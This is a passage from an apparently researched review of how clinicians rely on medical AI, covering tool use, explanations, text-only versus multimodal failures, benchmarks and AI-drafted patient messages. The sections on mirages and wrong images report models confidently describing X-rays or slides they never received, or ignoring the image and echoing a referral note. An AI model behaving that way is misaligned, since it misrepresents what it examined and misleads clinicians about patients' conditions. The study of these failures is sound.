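Radiologists found the three formats similarly helpful, so asking staff which they preferred would not have shown a hospital the difference in accuracy. Length did not indicate accuracy either. The list was the longest output, at about 209 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step reasoning and 63 for the plain diagnosis.

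### Watching an AI use its tools

An LLM's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, as Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge. A system that searches a guideline or uses a clinical calculator gives the clinician something more reliable to check, because the guideline and the formula exist outside the model.

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians review 315 cases with images, divided among them. The physicians compared the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 when it could visibly search the literature, analyse images and use calculators with its reasoning when these tools were switched off. They then ranked the final answers from both versions, and from the older GPT-4o, by how willing they would be to adopt them.

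Visible tool use can help physicians check a model's recommendation. In one case, a young woman with poorly controlled asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it first considered adenosine, then searched for the drug's safety in asthma, found a guideline that advised against it and recommended verapamil instead. A physician could check the asthma in the notes and the warning in the guideline without working through the whole case again.

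The physicians trusted the reasoning the model produced with tools in 265 of the 315 cases (84.1%), most often because it cited literature or guidelines. But the model with tools was right in only about 110 cases, so at least 155 of the 265 sets of reasoning they trusted led to a wrong answer. When they distrusted the reasoning, it was most often because the model went round in circles or misapplied the evidence it had found.

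Yan and colleagues report that physicians over-relied on 23.9% of the model's wrong answers when it had tools (49 of about 205) and 27.4% when it did not (67 of about 245). As a share of all 315 cases, the rates are 15.6% and 21.3%. The difference between the two reported rates could be due to chance. The paper reports a highly significant advantage for the model with tools, but that test combined overreliance with "AI aversion", in which physicians ranked a correct answer second or third. Aversion rates were 4.6% with tools and 52.9% without, and this difference accounts for most of the result.

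These rates don't measure reliance. Physicians had to rank one of the three answers first in every case, so if all three were wrong, the study recorded overreliance whatever the physicians thought of them. If two were right, at least one of them had to come second or third, and the study recorded aversion. The physicians also didn't give their own diagnoses for comparison. The study does show that physicians preferred answers from a model whose tool use they could see, but these answers were also right more often, which may explain part of the preference.

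Tool use may also be less visible now. Yan and colleagues collected their data in June 2025 and chose o3 partly because newer models hide details of their tool use.

### When explanations help

Expert readers benefit most clearly when an explanation uses the signs they would look for themselves. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with such explanations than with AI predictions alone (p = 0.013), regardless of experience. But the gain could have come entirely from accepting more correct AI predictions, in which case the explanations did not protect against wrong ones. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found that explanations significantly increased clinicians' trust and confidence but not their accuracy. This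 combination is a concern for hospitals because confident clinicians have less reason to check.

Explanations often make no difference when they add nothing to what the clinician can already see. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. It reached 88.5% when they also saw maps of the areas that had influenced the AI, but this further gain was not significant. A neurosurgeon who has already found an abnormality learns little from a map of the same spot. The review rated only eight studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 118 non-experts compared types of explanation for understanding, trust and satisfaction, none of which shows whether people catch errors.

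Explanations are most likely to mislead when a system can produce equally persuasive reasons for any answer and the reader has no firm view of her own. This is often true of lay people, but it may also be true of a specialist reading about a disease outside her field. Before buying a system, hospitals could show staff its explanations for right and wrong outputs and ask them to identify the wrong ones. If staff can't, the explanations won't protect patients from the system's mistakes, though they may still help clinicians talk to patients.

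## How text-only and multimodal systems fail differently

A multimodal model can write a convincing description of a scan it did not use, or of one that nobody sent. Doctors naturally assume that an AI system's explanation of a scan is based on that scan, so they may be misled.

### From an image and a text to one answer

*Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a review, describes a typical medical model as an image module and a language module. Developers train the two together on images paired with text, such as chest X-rays and their radiology reports, so that the model learns which visual features go with which words. When a doctor submits an X-ray with a question, the image module usually divides the X-ray into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In most designs, another component converts those numbers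 into the form in which the language module receives words. The language module then processes the image and the question together and writes an answer one word at a time.

Each word in a multimodal model's answer can draw on the X-ray, the question, the patient's notes or anything the model learned in training, and the finished sentence doesn't show which. For example, "The heart is enlarged" may come from the outline of the heart on the X-ray or from a mention of heart failure in the notes. Because an answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares the model's answers with and without it, though this gives only indirect evidence.

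Training does surprisingly little to make a model look. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores every image. Under the usual training objective, the second model's extra loss (its penalty for poor predictions) is:

extra loss = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H measures uncertainty, A is the answer, Q is the question and V is the image. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and the second is the uncertainty that remains given the image as well. Suppose a common question in the training data is whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and the answer is no 95% of the time. The uncertainty before seeing the X-ray is only 0.29 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, so even a perfect reading can't reduce the loss by more than that. If the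 answers were evenly split, reading the X-ray could reduce the loss by up to one bit.

Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it answers as if it had the image most likely to accompany the question. To test a remedy, they trained ten models on questions paired with blank or wrong images, for which the correct response was to decline. The models answered between 45% and 88% of such questions before this training and between 3% and 18% afterward. However, one model then also declined 3.5% to 25% of questions that came with the right image, depending on the training run.

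### Different inputs, different mistakes

A text-only model depends on what someone wrote down, so it may reason well from a false premise, as ChatGPT did when it lacked the blood thinner dose. A multimodal model can also misread the image, ignore it in favour of the text, or invent its content. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain, gives the example of a patient who uploads an image of a broken vertebra but describes what sounds like a muscle strain. A model that follows the description may miss the fracture.

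When a multimodal system makes a wrong diagnosis, it can be hard to tell whether it misread the image or ignored it. In *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model*, a study of bone tumours, some wrong diagnoses matched the written history even though the image showed a 13 cm mass. The researchers used smartphone photographs of screens, with glare and distortion, to imitate what a small hospital might send. They had no clean images for comparison, so they could not say whether the model ignored a visible mass or the picture was too poor for the model to identify it.

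### Describing images that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, isolated the third mistake by sending the models no image. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories across medicine and other fields, and each question assumed an image (for example, "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?"). They counted an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

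When asked to name the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with appropriate anatomical detail. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a structured report, reporting clear lungs.

Mirages became more common when the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence. Most models then produced them 90% to 100% of the time. The models detected missing images more often through ordinary chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that other software uses. But this advantage seemed to disappear when the message included the words "Number of attachments: 1". A hospital program that adds such a line automatically could therefore hide a failed upload.

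To find out what models invent when an image is missing, the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that a message had one attachment and asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five types of medical image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Ahmed and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that images tend to enter training data because they show something noteworthy.

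This bias towards disease may not be general, because the researchers tested only one model and asked for a "final diagnosis", which suggests that there is something to diagnose. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found the opposite bias when they asked instead whether particular findings were present. They replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, and three multimodal models that normally used the image either declined to answer or said that the finding was absent. An invented normal result may stop anyone from looking further, while an invented disease may lead to unnecessary tests.

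Some newer models also answer without the evidence they need. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models questions from medicine and other fields with the right image, a blank one or an unrelated one. When the image was blank or unrelated, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 76% of the time without expressing uncertainty, Kimi K3 92% and GPT-5.4 97%. (The paper reports lower figures because it uses shares of all questions, including the quarter with the right image.) When Miah and colleagues also asked the models to classify the image, the rates fell to about 15%, 16% and 24%, so these models could often detect the problem when prompted to look for it.

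These rates are not comparable with those of Asadi and colleagues, who tested models with no image rather than a wrong one. They may also make the models look worse than they are, because a model given another patient's X-ray and a question about pneumonia may read that X-ray correctly but have no way to detect that it belongs to someone else. The results also do not show how models released since then behave.

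### Test scores without the images

Developers often support claims about a model's visual ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and they kept the most on the medical benchmarks.

That range exaggerates how much the models could work out from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 75% with images would keep two-thirds of its score without them by guessing at random. The paper's counts for three of the benchmarks also give a lower figure for Gemini 3 Pro, which kept between 47% and 55% of its accuracy, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept between 63% and 75%.

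Still, the text of these questions clearly contains more clues than their writers intended. The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, with every image removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, without seeing any X-rays. It did have the advantage of practice with that benchmark's style of question.

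GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell in most categories, including 23 of 30 on a general benchmark. They infer that a model uses some clues when it proceeds as if it had an image but not when it knowingly guesses. That is possible, but the instruction may just have made GPT-5.1 more cautious, and they tried this with only one model. Either way, benchmark designers who look for flawed questions by asking a model to guess will probably miss some.

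### Changing the image and keeping the question

Removing an image shows what a model can do without it, but not whether the model uses an image when it has one. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the image and keeping the question the same.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models that developers have since replaced. They used 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, while guessing would give 20%. Its score without images fell to 32.0% when the researchers reordered the options, and to 20% when they replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, apparently because it had been relying on familiar combinations of answers. GPT-4o had the lowest score without images, 3.4%, because it usually declined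 to answer, which was the safest behaviour.

For another 40 questions, Gu and colleagues substituted an image that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Some of the new images may have been harder to read. GPT-5's 51.7% is still well above chance, so it often followed the new image.

Lotfinia and colleagues made similar swaps with chest X-rays, using eight systems that anyone can download and 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question whatever the X-ray showed. Three other multimodal models did use the image. They changed 48% to 54% of their previously correct answers when the researchers swapped in an X-ray that made the opposite answer correct, but only 22% to 26% when the new X-ray had the same correct answer. They still kept about half of their answers after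 those answers had become wrong, though some of these errors could have been misreadings of the new X-ray.

Accuracy alone would have hidden much of how these systems fail. A text-only model scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, ahead of two of the multimodal models. It scored 91.8% on a subset in which every finding was present, because it answered yes to almost every question. On 200 cases split evenly between present and absent findings, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

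The models' confidence was also a poor guide to whether a correct answer depended on the part of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked as the evidence. The researchers blacked out that part and checked which correct answers changed. Before the blackout, the best-scoring multimodal model's average confidence was 97.9% for the answers that later changed and 99.7% for those that did not. An unchanged answer does not prove that the model made no use of the X-ray, since the rest of the image may contain enough evidence. In the same test, one radiologist changed 38% of their correct answers and another changed 13%.

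### Text, image or both

Multimodal models often do better with an image than without one, but the gain depends on how much the text already contains. In *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis*, a comparison of models from 2024, physicians gained far more from images than the models did, but physicians also scored much lower without images and so had more room to improve.

*Why Text Prevails* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that adding an image sometimes lowered accuracy. The chest X-ray result is weak evidence that models cannot use images, because the text already gave the findings from the X-ray. The researchers also shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels. In the Alzheimer's task, the text gave psychological and cognitive test results, and the images were three slices from a brain scan.

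| Study and task | Who answered | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis*, clinical cases | Physicians | about 40% | – | about 79% |
| | GPT-4o | about 71% | – | about 85% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60% | – | about 67% |
| Gu and colleagues, NEJM cases | GPT-5 | 67.6% | – | 80.9% |
| Gu and colleagues, JAMA cases | GPT-5 | 82.9% | – | 86.6% |
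| Dai and colleagues, stages of Alzheimer's disease | GPT-4o | 80.1% | 12.8% | 83.1% |
| Dai and colleagues, chest X-rays | GPT-4o | 46.0% | 38.0% | 41.0% |

All of these models are out of date, so their scores don't describe current systems. But text also mattered outside these tests. Lotfinia and colleagues cite research on clinical image challenges in which multimodal models were more accurate when the case contained more informative text.

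### A chest X-ray with a misleading referral note

Suppose a man with heart failure has become breathless over three days. His family doctor sends him for a chest X-ray with the note, "Known heart failure, probably fluid on the lungs." But the X-ray shows a collapsed right lung, which a drug that removes fluid won't treat.

A text-only system that receives the note would probably rank heart failure first. A good one might list a collapsed lung among the alternatives and advise the doctor to check the X-ray. If the hospital doctor has already missed the collapse on the X-ray and typed "no collapsed lung", the system may drop that alternative.

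A multimodal system that reads the X-ray correctly would report the collapsed lung and might point out that this conflicts with the note. A system that follows the note instead might write, "The heart is enlarged and there is fluid at both lung bases, consistent with heart failure." It could write the same sentence if it misread the X-ray, or if the upload failed and it received no X-ray.

That sentence is more misleading than the text-only answer because it looks like a second piece of evidence. If the note is right in 80 of 100 such referrals, a system that always repeats the note is right 80% of the time. A system that reads only the X-ray could also be right 80% of the time. If its mistakes are unrelated to those in the notes, it will be correct for about 16 of the 20 patients whose notes are wrong, while the first system will be correct for none of them. A hospital that compared the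 two by overall accuracy would find them equal, although the first gives the doctor no information beyond the note.

### Which errors a clinician can see

Some mistakes can be noticed from the answer itself. A text-only system that claims to have examined an X-ray must be wrong. A doctor may also notice that a multimodal system has described a pacemaker in a patient who has none, or compared the X-ray with an earlier one that does not exist. Most of the errors in the referral example could not be noticed this way.

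| What went wrong | What the doctor reads | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A text-only system relied on the misleading note | Heart failure, with reasons from the note | The original X-ray, or signs found on examining the patient |
| A multimodal system misread the X-ray | A plausible description of heart failure | The original X-ray |
| A multimodal system ignored the X-ray | The same description | The original X-ray |
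| The X-ray never reached the system | The same description | A record of the files the system received, or the original X-ray |
| The system received another patient's X-ray | A possibly accurate description of the wrong X-ray | The name and date on the image the system received |

Ahmed and colleagues consider it especially dangerous when the system reads the wrong image, because the answer looks normal. If the doctor opened the right X-ray in the patient's record, she would see that the description doesn't fit. But she might conclude that the system had misread the X-ray and leave the faulty connection unfixed, which could affect the next patient.

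Looking at the original X-ray also helps only if the clinician can interpret it. A radiologist might spot the collapsed lung in seconds, but a nurse or family doctor who consulted the system because she was unsure how to read the X-ray would need to ask a colleague.

Even the radiologist may not notice that the system ignored the X-ray if its answer is correct. When the note is right and the system merely repeats it, the X-ray will confirm the answer and give her another reason to trust the system. To detect the failure, she would have to submit the same note with a different X-ray and see whether the answer changed, but a correct answer gives her no reason to do so.

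## Whether input modality changes how far people rely

A doctor might trust an AI system more if she knows it has read the X-ray as well as the notes, or less if it describes something on the X-ray that she cannot see. No published experiment appears to have tested these effects by giving clinicians equally accurate advice from text-only and multimodal systems. Most of the studies that come close varied something else that people also call "modality".

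### Three meanings of modality

Suppose a nurse at a rural clinic photographs a patient's rash, and a doctor elsewhere asks an AI system about it. "Modality" could then mean any of these:

- **What the system takes in:** the photograph, the doctor's typed description of the rash, or both.
- **What the clinician can see:** the rash itself, the photograph, or nothing beyond what the nurse tells her over the phone.
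- **The form of the advice:** a one-word diagnosis, a paragraph of reasons, or the photograph with an area highlighted.

What the doctor examines, what the system receives as input, and the form of its output can vary independently. A doctor could study a photograph while a text-only system works from her description of it, or a multimodal system could read the photograph and send its answer to a doctor who never opens it. Both systems could return the same paragraph.

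The system's input determines which mistakes it makes, and may affect how much the doctor trusts it. What the doctor can see determines whether she can catch those mistakes. The form of the advice affects how persuasive it is and how long it takes to check.

Comparing the trial of wrong ChatGPT advice, which used written vignettes, with the experiment on wrong mammogram ratings can't isolate the effect of input modality, because almost everything else differed too, including the participants, the form of the advice and the way the researchers scored the results. A more basic problem is that no AI system took in the mammograms, because the researchers made up the ratings. The experiment shows how radiologists respond when they look at an image and believe that an AI has rated it, but not whether they would have responded differently to a system that had read only the patient's notes.

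### Written explanations and heat maps for the same X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) varied the form of the AI's advice, while the input was always a chest X-ray. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained to read chest X-rays, but not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. The AI suggested one finding for each, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The suggestion came alone for 20 X-rays, with a heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20.

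The researchers told participants that they were using four different AI models, but one image classifier made all the suggestions. The researchers chose cases so that the classifier was right 70% of the time.

Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only the written explanation were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who also saw a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map. Participants spent longer on cases with a written explanation (42.8 seconds) than on cases with no explanation (36.0 seconds), so haste does not explain the extra errors.

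Participants liked the written explanations best and the heat maps least. They also thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate.

An explanation can be accurate and still support a wrong diagnosis. Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. When the AI was wrong but its written explanation was comparatively accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

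The combination of text and heat map worked best when right suggestions came with good explanations and wrong ones with poor explanations. In those cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation. But explanations tended to do harm when their quality did not match that of the advice, and a doctor can't know beforehand which kind of case she is looking at.

Kayser and colleagues measured overreliance only in the loose sense, because participants never gave their own reading before they saw the suggestion. They generated the text with a small model they had trained on sentences from radiology reports, and current LLMs write far more fluently. Spitzer and colleagues found differences between formats among radiologists, but these cannot come from the input, because GPT-4 received the same images and case descriptions in every condition.

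### When two assessments agree

Developers could also show clinicians what a multimodal system concluded from each kind of input. If the X-ray points to one diagnosis and the notes to another, the doctor would know to look more closely. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which practitioners who worked with multimodal diagnostic systems asked for this kind of breakdown.

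Their own experiment tested the idea on used cars and involved no clinicians or patients. The 240 participants were adults in Germany or Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars, but not for a living. Each looked at 16 listings with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high.

The researchers asked GPT-5.1 to assess each listing three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. All participants saw the overall verdict based on both. Half of them also saw the two separate verdicts, and half of each group saw written explanations. The researchers chose listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, which meant that agreement did not make the overall verdict more likely to be right.

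| Separate verdicts | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, but hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed and shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed, but hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed and shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

When participants could see that the verdicts agreed, they followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 12.5 points when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 3.8 points, but only because the AI was right 75% of the time. If it had been right half the time and people had responded in the same way, their accuracy would have fallen by about 1.7 points.

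Visible disagreement did not change decisions. Mishra and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that showing the separate verdicts would help most when they conflicted. They suggest that participants may not have known how to interpret a conflict, since nothing on the screen presented it as a warning. Each written explanation also justified its own verdict without explaining why the other differed. Some participants may never have looked at the separate verdicts, but the researchers did not track whether they did.

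Ignoring disagreement between the separate verdicts was sensible in this experiment, because the overall verdict was no less accurate when they conflicted. The mistake was to treat agreement as confirmation. In a real medical system, agreement might add strong evidence that an answer is right, or none. Suppose one assessment uses only the X-ray and another uses only the notes, each answers yes or no, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so an answer they share is right 94% of the time. If the X-ray assessment just repeats the one based on the notes, the two always agree, and the shared answer is right only 80% of the time.

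A doctor would see the same display in both situations. Because multimodal models sometimes describe images they have not used, a hospital would have to check that the X-ray assessment depends on the X-ray before showing it as a second opinion. The car experiment guarded against copying by giving GPT-5.1 only the photographs for one assessment and only the specifications for the other, but both assessments came from the same model and could share its errors about car prices.

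Clinicians might handle conflicting assessments better than car buyers do, since they often have to reconcile a test result with a patient's history. Participants who knew more about cars did override wrong advice more often. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether input modality affects reliance, even among car buyers, because the AI's overall verdict used both photographs and specifications in every condition. The conditions differed only in how much of the AI's working participants could see.

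### A study that changed the input and the model

Song and colleagues varied the AI's input in an August 2026 *Radiology* study. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with help from an LLM. In one set-up, GPT-5 received clinical information and a radiologist's written description of the images. In the other, the older GPT-4o received the same clinical information but the images instead of the description.

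GPT-5, which was given written descriptions, was right in 76% of cases, and GPT-4o was right in 27%. The study therefore changed the input, the model and the accuracy together. Readers would have had good reason to rely more on the text-based system, because it was right almost three times as often. AuntMinnie credits the written descriptions with the rise in accuracy, but some of it must be due to the better model, and the study cannot show how much.

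The text-based system also had help from a radiologist, who had already picked out the key findings from the images. A text-only system would often lack this help in practice. For example, a family doctor who consults an AI because she can't interpret a scan couldn't describe its key findings.

The study is more informative about the form of the advice. Better-written rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept incorrect ones (odds ratio 1.71). At that odds ratio, a reader who would otherwise accept 40% of incorrect suggestions would accept about 53%. In one case, the LLM wrongly suggested that a lump on a woman's chest wall was a synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer. Its rationale scored four out of five for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis.

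Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). This is some evidence that expertise protects against a persuasive rationale. However, there were only ten readers, and the experts may have started with the right diagnosis more often.

### Disclaimers in text and image answers

People might also rely differently on answers to written questions and answers about images if one kind came with more warnings. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) describes a test of models released between 2022 and 2025. The researchers submitted 500 written medical questions and 1,500 medical images, and looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

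The share of answers to written questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For answers about images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the first decline partly reflects which models the researchers tested. But disclaimers also became rarer within one product, GPT-4o, which included them in 11.7% of its answers about mammograms in the May 2024 version and in none in the November version.

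The averages for 2025 suggest that text and image answers had become equally unlikely to carry a disclaimer. However, the image average of 1.05% does not match the rates Sharma and colleagues give for individual models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 added no disclaimers to image answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet added them only to answers about skin, and to just 3.1% of those. Gemini 2.0 Flash added them to 26.9% of answers about mammograms, 68.8% about chest X-rays and 26.0% about skin. A simple average of the four models is about 10%, and nearly all of it comes from Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to only 2.1% of its answers to written questions.

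One model's answers included warnings much more often for images than for text, while the other models' answers rarely included them for either. The questions also differed, because with an image the researchers asked something like "What does my chest X-ray mean?", while the written questions covered subjects such as drug interactions and mental health. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports the opposite for back pain, with a large drop in disclaimers in its test with images, but only as a descriptive observation.

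The number of disclaimers found also depends heavily on how a disclaimer is defined. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, but *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* did, and found a disclaimer or referral advice in 99% of answers. Developers have considerable freedom over disclaimers because no consistent, enforceable rule requires them across jurisdictions, as Morton notes in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*.

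These figures describe what models write, not whether people rely less on an answer that carries a warning. A disclaimer that appears equally often on right and wrong answers can't help a reader tell them apart, so at best it would make the reader more cautious about both.

### The experiment that is missing

Other recent studies also do not compare people's reliance across input modalities. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* gave 97 participants complex kidney cases that combined several kinds of information, but it compared AI assistance with no AI. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested models without any clinicians. It found no overall difference between image and text cases in how easily misleading cues swayed the models, but the effect of modality on how often models followed the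 cues varied by model. An experiment that compared one text-only product with one multimodal product might therefore measure something specific to those products rather than a general effect of modality.

A better experiment would give clinicians the same cases, each with notes and an X-ray, and record a first answer before any advice appeared. It would then randomly assign them to one of three versions of the advice:

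| Version | What the AI received | Reasons the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | Notes | Reasons based on the notes |
| Multimodal, same reasons | Notes and X-ray | The same reasons, word for word |
| Multimodal, X-ray described | Notes and X-ray | The same reasons, plus a description of the X-ray |

All three versions would give the same diagnosis with the same stated confidence, and would be wrong on the same cases. Clinicians would know what input the AI had received. Any difference in reliance between the text-only version and the multimodal version with the same reasons would come from that knowledge alone. Any difference between the two multimodal versions would come from the description. To avoid deceiving participants, researchers could run real text-only and multimodal systems and keep only the cases on which both gave the same diagnosis.

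The main outcomes would be RAIR and RSR. If the multimodal versions raised RAIR and lowered RSR, clinicians would be following the AI more whether it was right or wrong. If they raised both, clinicians would be better at choosing when to follow it.

A description of the X-ray could either reduce or increase reliance on the AI's advice. A radiologist who reads that there is fluid at the base of the lungs, and sees none, has a new reason to reject the advice. A family doctor who is less sure what fluid looks like may take the description as further evidence for the advice. The experiment should therefore include both kinds of doctor. Researchers could also hide the X-ray from some participants to test how much the description's effect depends on seeing the image.

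The advice would have to be wrong fairly often, because only cases where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong count towards RSR. Suppose RSR is 65% with text-only advice, about the same as with CORA, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. They would need about 170 such cases for each version. Chanda and colleagues' CORA study had only 48 such cases in 736 decisions. At that rate, each version would require about 2,600 decisions.

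A modality experiment needs an impractical number of diagnoses when the AI is very accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and in 81 of those the pathologist had already been wrong without it. That left at most 39 diagnoses that could count towards RSR, and the pathologist switched from right to wrong in 12 of them. At these rates, each version of the experiment would need about 23,000 diagnoses.

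Planting errors in the AI's advice would make the study manageable. If the advice were wrong on five of 20 cases, and clinicians were right 70% of the time on their own, each clinician would contribute about 3.5 useful cases for RSR and 4.5 for RAIR. About 50 clinicians per version, or 150 in total, would then be enough, though in practice the study would need somewhat more because one clinician's decisions tend to resemble each other. As in other planted-error experiments, such frequent errors could make participants unusually suspicious.

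Even with a clear result, a hospital would not know which kind of system to buy, because real text-only and multimodal systems make different mistakes. If a text-only system were wrong on 10% of the cases that clinicians get right, and their RSR were 70%, they would lose three of every 100 right answers. If a multimodal system were wrong on only 5% of those cases, they would lose 2.5, even if their RSR fell to 50%. The multimodal system's errors would then harm fewer patients, even though clinicians would be worse at resisting them.

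## Drafts, missed findings and loss of skill in daily work

In most of the experiments so far, clinicians were asked to make a diagnosis. In routine work, they often edit AI drafts instead, such as replies to patients' messages. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help staff with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

### Errors that physicians sent to patients

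Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians catch mistakes in such drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area worked through 18 patient messages. Each message came with an AI draft to edit and send. Four drafts contained errors. One misspelt a drug's name, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

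At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the four errors, and only one corrected them all. Between 35% and 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited.

Some physicians edited the drafts but still missed the errors. At least 65% of the 20 physicians missed each error, but at most 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least four physicians edited each flawed draft without correcting the error. A hospital that treated any edit as proof of a proper review would have overlooked these cases.

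Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. These opinions had some basis, because 14 of the 18 drafts contained none of these errors. But the physicians could judge the drafts only by the errors they had noticed. Biro and colleagues suspect that the many sound drafts made physicians less vigilant, as one would expect from the attention account of automation bias.

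The experiment had no group of physicians who wrote their own replies. Even without a draft, some of the 20 physicians might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug or not known the current vaccine guidance. The miss rates therefore measure overreliance only in the loose sense. The misspelt drug name is a clearer case, because a physician writing her own reply would have had no draft to copy the mistake from.

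### What a fluent draft leaves out

Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the draft about the sick child, which gave generic advice about stomach viruses and did not mention a condition that needed emergency treatment. The advice could have been good for a different child, so a physician looking for false statements might have found nothing to correct.

Some errors are easier to catch than omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write up consultations, cites evidence that having people check notes produced by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Checking may work well there because a misheard word often looks out of place in its sentence. An omission leaves no such sign, so to find one a physician has to go back to the patient's message and work out what she would have written herself.

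Some omissions are also predictable. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared the content of clinicians' replies with drafts from three small LLMs that hospitals can run themselves. These are the shares of replies and drafts that contained each kind of content, before the researchers adapted the models to the task:

| Content | Clinicians' replies | AI drafts |
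|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment planning | 19% | 82% |

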